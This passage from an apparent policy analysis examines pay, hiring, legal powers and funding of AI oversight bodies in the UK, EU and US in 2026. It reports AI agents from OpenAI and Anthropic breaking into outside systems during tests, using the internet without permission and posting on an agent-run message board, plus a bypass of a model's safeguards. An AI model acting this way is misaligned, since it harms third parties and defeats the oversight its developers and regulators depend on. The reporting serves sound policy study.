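The British pay advantage also disappears outside technical work. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that the AI Office pays policy and legal staff the same $52,000–109,000, while AISI pays its policy staff $49,000–74,000 and its lawyers $58,000–101,000. Companies' European offices pay both groups roughly $199,000–290,000, excluding shares, so a regulator preparing a case against a developer may struggle to keep its lawyers as well as its engineers.

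### From the advert to the first day

American agencies have to fit AI jobs into a pay and classification system designed in the 1940s for clerical work, according to the Partnership for Public Service. Many agencies have no recruiters who know the field. They also have no money for tests of technical skill, which will make it difficult to comply with the Chance to Compete Act, a 2024 federal law that requires them to assess such skills instead of relying on candidates' own descriptions.

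Mahmood agrees about pay and slow hiring. He adds that strong job protections make managers reluctant to hire anyone they might later need to dismiss. He also thinks that diversity programmes put experts off, but his evidence for this is weak. He cites a survey in which 47% of workers thought differences in performance were recognised in a meaningful way, which is a finding about management rather than diversity programmes.

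Recruitment in Brussels takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. His institute donates to Transformer's publisher, but his claim is plausible because good engineers with several offers have little reason to wait.

The AI Office can employ only EU citizens, which limits its pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that few Europeans have the right skills. Many of those who do move to the United States or prefer European centres such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels. The office also faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any written rule requires this and suspects an unspoken political preference instead. Such a preference is hard for an applicant to challenge and can slow a decision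 even when one candidate is clearly the best.

Each of these obstacles shrinks the pool of candidates left by the others. Suppose half of suitable candidates are EU citizens, half of those would be willing to live in Brussels, and half of the remainder are still available after a long recruitment process. The AI Office could then hire one in eight. Ending the delay would double that to one in four without raising pay.

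AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and will sponsor their visas, but security vetting limits what newcomers can do. AISI tells applicants that ordinary Security Clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and that the highest level usually requires ten. Some posts need no vetting, but one advertised in 2025, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, required Security Clearance and a willingness to undergo the higher vetting. An expert who has just arrived from California could start testing models but might have to wait years to do secret work.

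### Shares, short terms and political risk

Mahmood writes that an expert who joins the US government from an AI company usually has to give up private income and sell most of their shares in technology companies. The rule is sensible, because nobody who owns OpenAI shares should judge OpenAI's models. But it makes the move cost the expert much more than the difference in salary, particularly if the shares would have kept rising.

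Short contracts make it harder to justify leaving a company for government. Someone who takes a one-year or two-year post soon has to look for work again, and the most likely employers are the companies they dealt with in government. The European Commission planned to fill 48 of its 53 proposed posts with contract staff and seconded national experts, so the AI Office may have to refill many of these jobs repeatedly.

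Senior appointments at CAISI also carry a political risk. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's director after learning that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. This risk gives people who have worked at AI developers, and so have the most useful experience, more reason than other candidates not to apply.

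When the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, a Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment was always going to be temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November. On 12 October, Reuters carried a report by The Information that the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. Anyone considering a senior job at CAISI would have struggled to find out who their manager would be.

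### Paying more and hiring faster

American agencies can supplement ordinary pay with annual bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management. But total pay can't exceed $250,600, so someone earning $195,200 can receive at most $55,400 more, or 28%. The 50% bonus is therefore of little use for the senior specialists who are hardest to recruit.

The personnel office could lift the limit for some AI jobs through "critical position pay". The Institute for Progress points to two other routes, which are NIST's separate authorities for senior scientific posts and "excepted service" appointments, which are largely exempt from standard hiring rules. It expects CAISSI to need them for senior researchers and team leaders. All these powers exist, but neither Mahmood nor the institute counts how many AI experts the government has hired through them.

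Agencies are also exempt from most of the usual hiring procedure for technical AI roles through 2028. Job listings show that they often use this exemption. Mahmood thinks it makes choosing among candidates easier but does little to attract good ones, so faster procedures probably need to be combined with better pay or more interesting work.

He suggests that Congress let each agency hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the hiring rules and the normal pay range, as the Pentagon already can with other experts. Twenty people is a small number for a large department, but they could fill nearly every post at CAISSI if the centre had the money to pay them. On the Institute for Progress's assumptions, CAISSI's $10 million a year would support about 22 staff.

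### Borrowing people

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and government-funded research centres, which can share the cost. A separate Pentagon scheme brings in people from private companies for limited terms, and Mahmood wants to extend it to AI roles across the government. The Institute for Progress considers borrowing staff a stopgap that would not be enough even for a limited version of CAISSI.

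Fellowships can bring in more people at once. In December 2025 the personnel office announced the US Tech Force, which takes cohorts of 1,000 fellows for one or two years. In the first month more than 35,000 people expressed interest, over 35 for every place in a cohort. This is good evidence that many technologists would consider government work, but expressing interest takes less effort than applying, and few of the 35,000 may know how to test a frontier model.

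The agencies pay the fellows' salaries themselves. Mahmood proposes that Congress provide $50 million to cover a third of the cost, which implies an average salary of $150,000 for 1,000 fellows. That would help an agency with a small budget, but the agency would still lose each fellow's experience after two years at most.

A reserve would require less commitment. Members could keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year, about half of a normal working year. Mahmood suggests $100 million for a Pentagon pilot, mainly to help the armed forces use AI. A reserve suits that purpose better than oversight, because a reservist who also works at Google can't credibly test a Google model and could learn a rival's secrets by testing its model.

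Hiring contractors avoids many of the limits on pay and nationality. The Institute for Progress argues that outsiders can do much of the research on hidden backdoors in models. It also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and partnerships at NIST. Company money would make recruitment easier, but the firms that CAISI tests would then be paying for part of its staff training.

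### What other governments could copy from AISI

AISI had around 250 staff two years after its launch. Its pay system was one of several unusual things it did at once, so nobody can say exactly how much pay contributed to that hiring. The highest package in the 2025 advert was £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 allowance for technical talent. The allowance lets AISI pay specialists more than twice their base salary while keeping that salary within civil service limits.

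The arrangement also saves money on pensions. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, which is about £20,000 for someone on the top package, while the same rate on the full £145,000 would cost £42,000. AISI's 2026 advert still gives £145,000 as the upper end of most offers, so the top rate seems to have stayed the same for a year while AISI competed for staff with some of the world's richest employers.

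The AI Security Institute's hiring process looks more like a technology company's than a ministry's. Applicants for technical roles send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, one of them with senior leaders. They don't have to answer in the rigid formats common in the civil service. At least half of the eight listings it had open in October 2026 were invitations to express interest, which let it find candidates before a post is ready.

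The work itself is another attraction. AISI offers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and opportunities to publish. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders had freed it from much of the usual government bureaucracy. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist who came from Google DeepMind, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that staff used this freedom to get results, and that the government then gave them more freedom.

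The hiring process would be the easiest part to copy, since any government can test candidates' skills properly and have senior staff interview them. A technical allowance would be harder for the AI Office to introduce because the Commission has rigid pay scales, but giving all 38 people in the safety unit the top British allowance would cost only about £2.9 million a year. For CAISI, the equivalent would be wider use of critical position pay.

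Other features of AISI depend on its circumstances. The AI Office is based in Brussels and can't move to London, but it could open a small branch in Paris or Amsterdam, much as AISI lets staff work from offices in cities such as Edinburgh and Bristol. The EU would have to change its employment rules to hire foreigners directly. Access to unreleased models depends partly on developers' goodwill, and the September dispute over American models showed how quickly AISI could lose that access.

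### Moving between government and AI companies

People who have worked at an AI company know things that its published documents leave out, such as which safety tests staff take seriously. The AI Office's safety unit hired Simon Möller from Google, and AISI hired Jade Leung from OpenAI. Leaving a company can also correct the views people held there. When Irving left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that "a bad take" and thinks companies' safety teams work within a fairly narrow set of strategies.

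Movement of staff between government and AI companies also creates conflicts of interest. A tester who hopes to work for Anthropic next year may hesitate to write a harsh report about it. Making officials sell their shares removes an existing financial stake, but doesn't address future job offers or loyalty to old colleagues. Banning officials from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave government would help with job offers, but would also make government jobs less attractive. A milder precaution is to keep people from working on their former employer's models for a while, though even that may be difficult for a team of five if three of them came from the same company.

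None of the three main bodies publishes a turnover rate, so it is unclear whether they lose staff faster than a normal research organisation. ABC News reports departures from CAISSI but doesn't say how many. Governments compete for staff with one another as well as with companies. Transformer found on LinkedIn that at least two people had left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, while Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from AISI to the AI Office.

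More is known about AISI's senior staff. Irving left in 2026 to move back to California for family reasons, though he planned to continue as an adviser. At the end of September, Leung stepped back from her full-time jobs as chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Neither gave pay as a reason, but people seldom mention pay publicly when they leave a job.

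Irving took colleagues with him. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the launch announcement for his new non-profit, lists researchers from AISI's alignment team among the founders. That team had run a £30 million research programme. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave the non-profit $160 million, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant is about twice AISI's planned annual budget of £60 million, though the group studies only one part of AISI's remit.

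The public may still benefit from the work of experienced staff who have left AISI. If the non-profit in California publishes its research, AISI can use the results for free. But AISI can't ask the non-profit to test a confidential model at short notice, and it has to replace people who knew how to get research used inside government. In October it was looking for a research director.

### Whether AI tools can make up for missing staff

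AI tools such as AISI's transcript software and South Korea's question generator already save overseers some work. AI should save them the most work on repetitive tasks, such as sorting incident reports or comparing a developer's safety documents with earlier versions.

Irving's group expects much more from automation and is investing heavily in it. Its founders argue that the best models can now make real progress on theoretical research. They have an interest in sounding optimistic, since they hope to raise more money, but they still want the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If a well-funded group built around automation needs that many people for alignment research alone, a public body with legal duties and several kinds of risk to cover is unlikely to manage with a handful.

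Overseers also have less freedom to automate than researchers. A person still has to check test results for cheating and for failures caused by faulty questions. A tester who uses one of a developer's models to judge another may miss faults the two share. Developers have the same tools, so the amount of work to check can grow as fast as overseers' ability to check it. Automation will probably reduce the need for junior analysts first, leaving governments to compete for the senior specialists they already find hardest to hire.

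## Is money the main thing that public overseers lack?

In the United States and the United Kingdom, the oversight failures of 2026 had more to do with law and politics than with money. CAISSI appears to have tested Anthropic's most powerful models before the government acted against them, but other officials made that decision. No American or British body had a legal right to know what AI agents were doing inside the laboratories. In the EU and New York, which have laws to enforce, the shortage of staff matters more.

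### Four explanations for weak oversight

Overseers may lack money, a right to information, political backing or reliable ways to test models. Oversight would likely fail in different ways depending on which of these is missing.

| Explanation | What it would lead us to expect |
|---|---|
| Too little money | The body skips tests or finishes them late, and improves when its budget rises |
| No right to information | The body learns of events from the press, or when a company chooses to tell it |
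| No political backing | The body has results in time, but officials ignore or suppress them |
| Immature methods | Competent testers look at the same evidence and disagree about the danger |

Several of these can be true at once. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames agency cuts, contradictory policy and outside interests. A rough way to separate them is to imagine a body with ten times its budget and nothing else changed. If events would have gone much the same way, money was not the main constraint.

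### Who had access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It gave 12 American technology and financial firms early access to repair their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies. The government later approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic expanded that list by about 50.

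Some public bodies had access to the model and others did not. In April, according to Axios, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, did not have it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the president had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million.

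Lack of money seems to explain CISA's delay in getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at the agency had slowed its access. When CISA received the model in June, the White House had not given it clear guidance on using it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). A larger budget would have paid for people to use the model, but CISA would still have needed Anthropic's permission and the White House's instructions.

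### How the government took two models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June.

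The next day the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at President Trump's direction, then required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that night.

Accounts differ on CAISSI's part in the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee the order "was based on our evaluation" of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISSI. Transformer, by contrast, describes cabinet members, presidential advisers and business leaders competing for influence, with CAISSI's tests counting for little. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Politico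 report that officials had told Anthropic the NSA had verified the flaw. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives another motive, a suspicion that a Chinese group had used Mythos.

It is also unclear what CAISSI concluded. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites an American official who said that CAISSI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISSI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can have a gap. Still, if CAISSI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its evaluation was an odd reason to withdraw the model. Both accounts come from interested parties, and CAISSI has published nothing that would settle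 the matter.

The two sides also disagreed about what the flaw meant. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration that Amazon had obtained from Fable. Cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter. Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities.

Anthropic notes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on the discovery of a bypass. It has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a bypass on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. More money for research would help, but slowly. Even the Institute for Progress, which argues for a much larger CAISI, describes testing models against deliberate attack as an open research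 problem.

A better-funded CAISSI might have found the flaw before Amazon did, and Anthropic could then have fixed it before the release. This is the best argument that more money would have changed events in June. After the release, though, better test results would have gone to the same officials, who had no clear law to apply. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood "on very shaky legal ground". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argues that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but private, one-off orders like this one.

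The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2026), Lutnick said Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on future releases. Officials had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government could therefore influence a release without a licensing law, but companies could not know in advance what would satisfy it.

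### The halt to CAISSI's public reports

On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on models. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISSI was to continue testing internally while agencies carried out the president's order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story.

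That order requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave other agencies work that CAISI was already doing. A few weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

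The security reason has some merit, because a report on where a model's safeguards fail could guide an attacker. But it only justifies leaving out certain details, and AISI still publishes results for named models. The halt was also incomplete, since CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's report. Kimi K3 is Chinese, and officials may be more willing to publish unflattering results about foreign models, but one case is weak evidence of that.

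Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role in protecting critical systems but argued that public findings help other researchers, and that CAISSI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek let American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let CAISSI publish "to the extent possible". His objection is hard to dismiss as partisan, because he is a Republican and had accepted the administration's security aims. In November, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing.

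A tenfold budget would not have prevented the halt. CAISSI had already done the research, and publishing a finished report costs very little.

### Reporting to the White House

Citing two former government officials, the Associated Press reported in November that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Closer White House control had probably begun much earlier. In October, Reuters reported a senior Commerce official's claim that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, Cairncross may already have been helping to run CAISSI when he told it to stop publishing.

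Critics fear that the arrangement will politicise the centre's work, and that officials could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decision-makers.

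The Mythos episode somewhat supports the optimistic reading. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, held technical meetings while cabinet members negotiated. If his staff had worked alongside the decision-makers, they could at least have explained what their tests showed.

The critics have the stronger case as long as CAISI cannot publish, because outsiders cannot compare its findings with what officials do. The closer ties had also brought no extra money from Congress by early December. If the centre resumes publishing reports, including some that embarrass American companies, the worry about its independence will weaken considerably.

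### Who discovered the July incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a detailed timeline of its case, and Anthropic published its own account.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest break-in disclosed | July | April |
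| First warning inside the company | Late May | 23 July |
| Who noticed the break-in first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review of old tests |
| Date the company went public | 21 July | 30 July |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found that its own agents were responsible.

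OpenAI had missed an earlier chance. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and posting on an improvised message board that agents used. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious the May activity was. The main attack began on 8 July, about six weeks after the first warning.

Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review more than 141,000 test runs. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything.

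No public body discovered either company's role. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI identified itself. The government therefore knew of an attack but not who was behind it. On 23 July a White House official said Kratsios had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the company to request a briefing.

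### Whether a better-funded body could have known sooner

A larger CAISI with the same powers would probably have learned of the Hugging Face attack when everyone else did, because it had no right to watch OpenAI's internal tests or read the company's security alerts. Congress has not passed a law defining AI incidents or setting out how companies should report them, according to Axios. State laws did not cover this kind of case. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but the AI Office could not enforce that duty until August.

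Even a strict reporting rule might have changed little if it applied only to incidents that a company had identified. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the attack publicly the next day. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied to the company and covered the attack, the report would not have been due until 23 July. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for up to three months, and the deadline for reporting them would not have started until the company's own review.

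A rule covering near misses could have done much more. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access, its May warning might have reached a public body weeks before the attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the case shows the need for better rules on sharing information. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that companies face less pressure to disclose incidents that harm nobody outside the company. It cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who fears that the known cases are only "the tip of the iceberg".

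Money would matter once a public body had the right to see a company's records. Reading Anthropic's 141,000 runs at one minute each would take 2,350 hours, well over a year of one person's work. Software can pick out the suspicious ones much faster, and Anthropic found worrying transcripts on the first day of its review. A small team with access to the records might have caught the April incidents in May. AISI's July incident supports this, because AISI was running the test itself and noticed the problem through its own monitoring.

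The only outside investigation of OpenAI's incident shows the limits of voluntary access. OpenAI asked the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. Their 91-page report was useful, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. An investigator with legal powers could also have asked why nobody acted on the warning in May.

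### The case for self-policing

Someone could also cite the July incidents to argue that companies should mainly police themselves. Developers know their models best, and only they can watch every internal test as it runs. OpenAI announced that it was responsible a day after finding out, and Anthropic searched its records without being ordered to. Anthropic had also held Mythos back from the public when no law required it to.

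Supporters of light regulation fear that requiring government approval would slow American companies while foreign rivals and criminals carried on. In May, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles said the administration would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy", AEI reported. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation meant more national security. They have a fair point, since officials in the Mythos episode withdrew products used by hundreds of millions of people over a flaw whose importance experts disputed.

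The administration has largely followed this approach. By August it had turned its case-by-case talks with developers into a voluntary review framework. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* calls this framework a regulatory "black box" because so much of it is secret. The framework excludes open-source models and encourages companies to share other models as close to public release as possible, so testers may have little time. Axios found that it has no guidelines for reporting incidents to the public. In September, after more reports of AI systems escaping control, Trump added the voluntary safety pact, which has no announced way of checking that companies comply.

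One reply is that voluntary restraint depends on who runs the company. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* asks what would happen if the next model of this kind came from a less cautious developer, or from one that published the model's weights. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praises Anthropic's choice but argues that it is not a governance scheme. In November 2025, months before Mythos, CNAS (2025) predicted that voluntary information-sharing would probably be insufficient as companies came to have more to lose from openness.

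The July incidents expose another weakness, because a company can't correct a problem it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic took up to three months to discover its own cases. Both companies had strong reasons to avoid such an embarrassment and far more money than any public tester. An outside check might not have found the incidents sooner, but it would have given someone without a product to launch a reason to look for them.

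The framework is also less voluntary than it sounds. When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". So companies face the threat of sanctions but have no published rules to follow. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

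Some developers want binding rules. Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win regulation that suited it. His accusation is a reason to examine the details of any rule a company proposes, but it doesn't make self-policing more reliable.

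Companies will have to do most of the daily monitoring under any system, because no government could watch every test. The pact would be more convincing if it required them to report near misses and let a public body inspect a sample of their records. It would still do little about open models, whose release, Lawfare notes, may be impossible to undo. Lawfare also warns that another crisis could push officials to adopt rules that are too strict.

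### Which limit binds where

The tightest limit differs from one body to the next, and the judgements below could change with a new law or budget.

| Body | Tightest limit in late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Political backing, then legal authority | Officials stopped its reports, and its tests had little influence on the Mythos decision |
| AISI | Legal authority | It lost access to unreleased American models for 17 days |
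| EU AI Office | Staff | Two investigations could occupy over a quarter of its safety and compliance staff |
| National authorities in the EU | Money and staff | Most countries had not designated theirs by March |
| New York's DIGIT | Staff, then the power to inspect | It hired its first full-time employee in September |

Canada's institute is in much the same position as AISI, but with a smaller budget. Too little is public about what China's regulator spends, or how well it checks companies' filings, to say which limit matters most there.

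AISI's loss of access in September is the clearest example of funding not being enough without authority. It had far more money than CAISSI but still depended on companies' willingness to share models. By contrast, the AI Act gave the EU's national authorities substantial powers, but many governments did not set them up in time, which helped to delay the main high-risk rules.

In June, the Bureau of Industry and Security had the legal tools to restrict a model within hours and an enforcement budget of $122 million, but no published standard for deciding which models were too dangerous. It is now seeking $301 million for enforcement. That would pay for many more investigators, but Congress or the Commerce Department would still have to write the standard.

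Money would become CAISSI's tightest limit almost as soon as Congress gave it legal powers and protected its right to publish. Under the Institute for Progress's assumptions, its appropriation can pay for about 22 people. Stationing two inspectors at each of five laboratories would take ten of them, leaving about 12 to run every test, write standards and study foreign models.

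## Could companies pay for oversight, or private auditors carry it out?

AI companies could easily afford to pay for public oversight. The Institute for Progress estimated that a fully equipped CAISSI would cost $84 million a year, which is less than three days of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, put by Reuters at more than $12 billion. Companies could also pay private auditors to do much of the testing, which would avoid government pay limits. Either way, overseers might come to depend on the companies they oversee. That risk depends mostly on who sets the payment and who chooses the auditor.

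### How other regulators charge companies

The FDA has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992, when Congress authorized the fees. In fiscal 2026 a company paid $4.68 million to submit a drug that needed clinical data, and about $442,000 a year for each prescription product on the market. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

A company owes the application fee when it applies, so the FDA earns no more from it by approving a drug. But the yearly fee applies only to approved products, which gives the agency a small financial interest in approval. Industry has more influence over the terms, because the FDA negotiates review deadlines with drug companies every five years before Congress renews the fees. The present terms run out in September 2027. Congress also protects public funding by letting the FDA charge these fees only if its ordinary funding stays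 above a minimum.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it licenses. In fiscal 2025, fees covered roughly $800 million of its $944 million budget. It charges yearly fees for shared costs and billed companies $318 an hour that year for reviewing their applications. If CAISI billed at the same rate, a test that took 1,000 staff hours would cost the developer $318,000. Hourly billing is hard on newcomers with unfamiliar designs, so Congress ordered a lower rate for companies developing advanced reactors, which became $148 an hour in October 2025. Small AI developers might need a similar discount.

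The European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. The fees totalled about €45 million for 2024 and €58 million for 2025. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year, so a company that made a loss that year pays nothing. Meta complained that this leaves profitable companies to pay for the others, however much work the others cause.

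Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court. The Commission had divided the costs based on each platform's average number of monthly users, and had set out that method in its decisions on individual companies. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the method should have been set out in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and national governments can block. It annulled the two companies' fee decisions but kept them in effect for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, to give the Commission time to correct the procedure. Legislators could avoid such disputes by putting the formula in the law. New York's RAISE Act doesn't define its "proportionate" shares, so its regulator may face a similar challenge.

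A profit-based cap would suit AI badly. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, lost billions of dollars in 2025, so under the platform rules it would have owed nothing for that year. Alphabet, Google's parent, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so the most it could have owed is about $50 million, more than half the cost of an equipped CAISSI.

### What a charge would cost developers

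Revenue or AI spending would be a better basis. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier models, defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that, over three years, has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion on AI development. As a cautious estimate, five companies that only just met this definition would together have about $8.3 billion in revenue and $16.7 billion in AI spending each year.

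The table also shows the cost of doubling the AI Office's staff budget. The Commission's pay rates imply that the current staff cost at most €27 million a year, or about $31 million.

| Basis for the charge | $84 million for CAISSI | $31 million for the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue of five companies at the threshold, $8.3 billion | 1.0% | 0.37% |
| Yearly AI spending of the same five, $16.7 billion | 0.50% | 0.19% |
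| OpenAI's revenue in 2025, about $13 billion | 0.65% | 0.24% |
| Alphabet's revenue in 2024, about $350 billion | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The first two rows overstate the burden because the real companies are far above the thresholds. Split equally, the $84 million would cost each of the five companies $16.8 million a year. They spend billions on computing, so they could afford the fee, though a sum that size might matter to a start-up.

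American law is a bigger obstacle. Congress has to authorise a fee and usually has to approve the agency's spending of the proceeds each year, so CAISI would still depend on the appropriations committees. But fees would let Congress expand the centre without taking money from NIST's other laboratories.

Two recent proposals differ in how much they would charge. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would let CAISSI collect fees from auditors and large developers, in addition to authorising $100 million a year for 2027–2029. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, but its fees could only cover the cost of registering developers, and it authorises no money for anything else. Taxpayers would therefore pay for most of the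 government's new work under the bill, which seems odd when it is aimed at companies with billions in revenue.

### Voluntary money and free access

Some companies already support public bodies voluntarily. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of the £27 million in AISI's Alignment Project, a research fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft also promised support, and other backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The fund's first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

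OpenAI's funding gives it little influence over AISI's tests, because the money goes to outside researchers and AISI could test models without it. Researchers who hope for a second grant have more reason than AISI to avoid offending a funder. It helps that the project has many funders. It also has an expert advisory board, but one adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, and another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. AISI could address this by keeping advisers out of decisions that affect their own companies and by publishing who made each grant decision.

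OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the UK's biosecurity initiative model credits that could be worth up to £200 million, Reuters reported in October 2026. That maximum would exceed the £165 million of public money for the initiative. But credits are worth less than cash because they buy only the donor's own models, and they cost the donor less than their list price. The final amount could also be much smaller than £200 million.

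Credits can also gradually make public scientists dependent on the company that provides them. Scientists who build their software around one company's model will find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. Nobody has asked the biosecurity laboratory to regulate OpenAI or Anthropic, but the same government tests their models and may one day want to punish them. Ministers could reduce the risk by requiring the laboratory's software to work with several models and by budgeting now for the year the credits end.

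In the United States, the EPIC Act, introduced in the previous Congress and again in this one, would create a NIST foundation through which companies could also support public work on AI. The Institute for Progress wants the foundation to pay for extras such as fellowships, but acknowledges that CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work. Donations suit fellowships, which can end if a donor loses interest, but testing has to continue regardless if it is to work as oversight.

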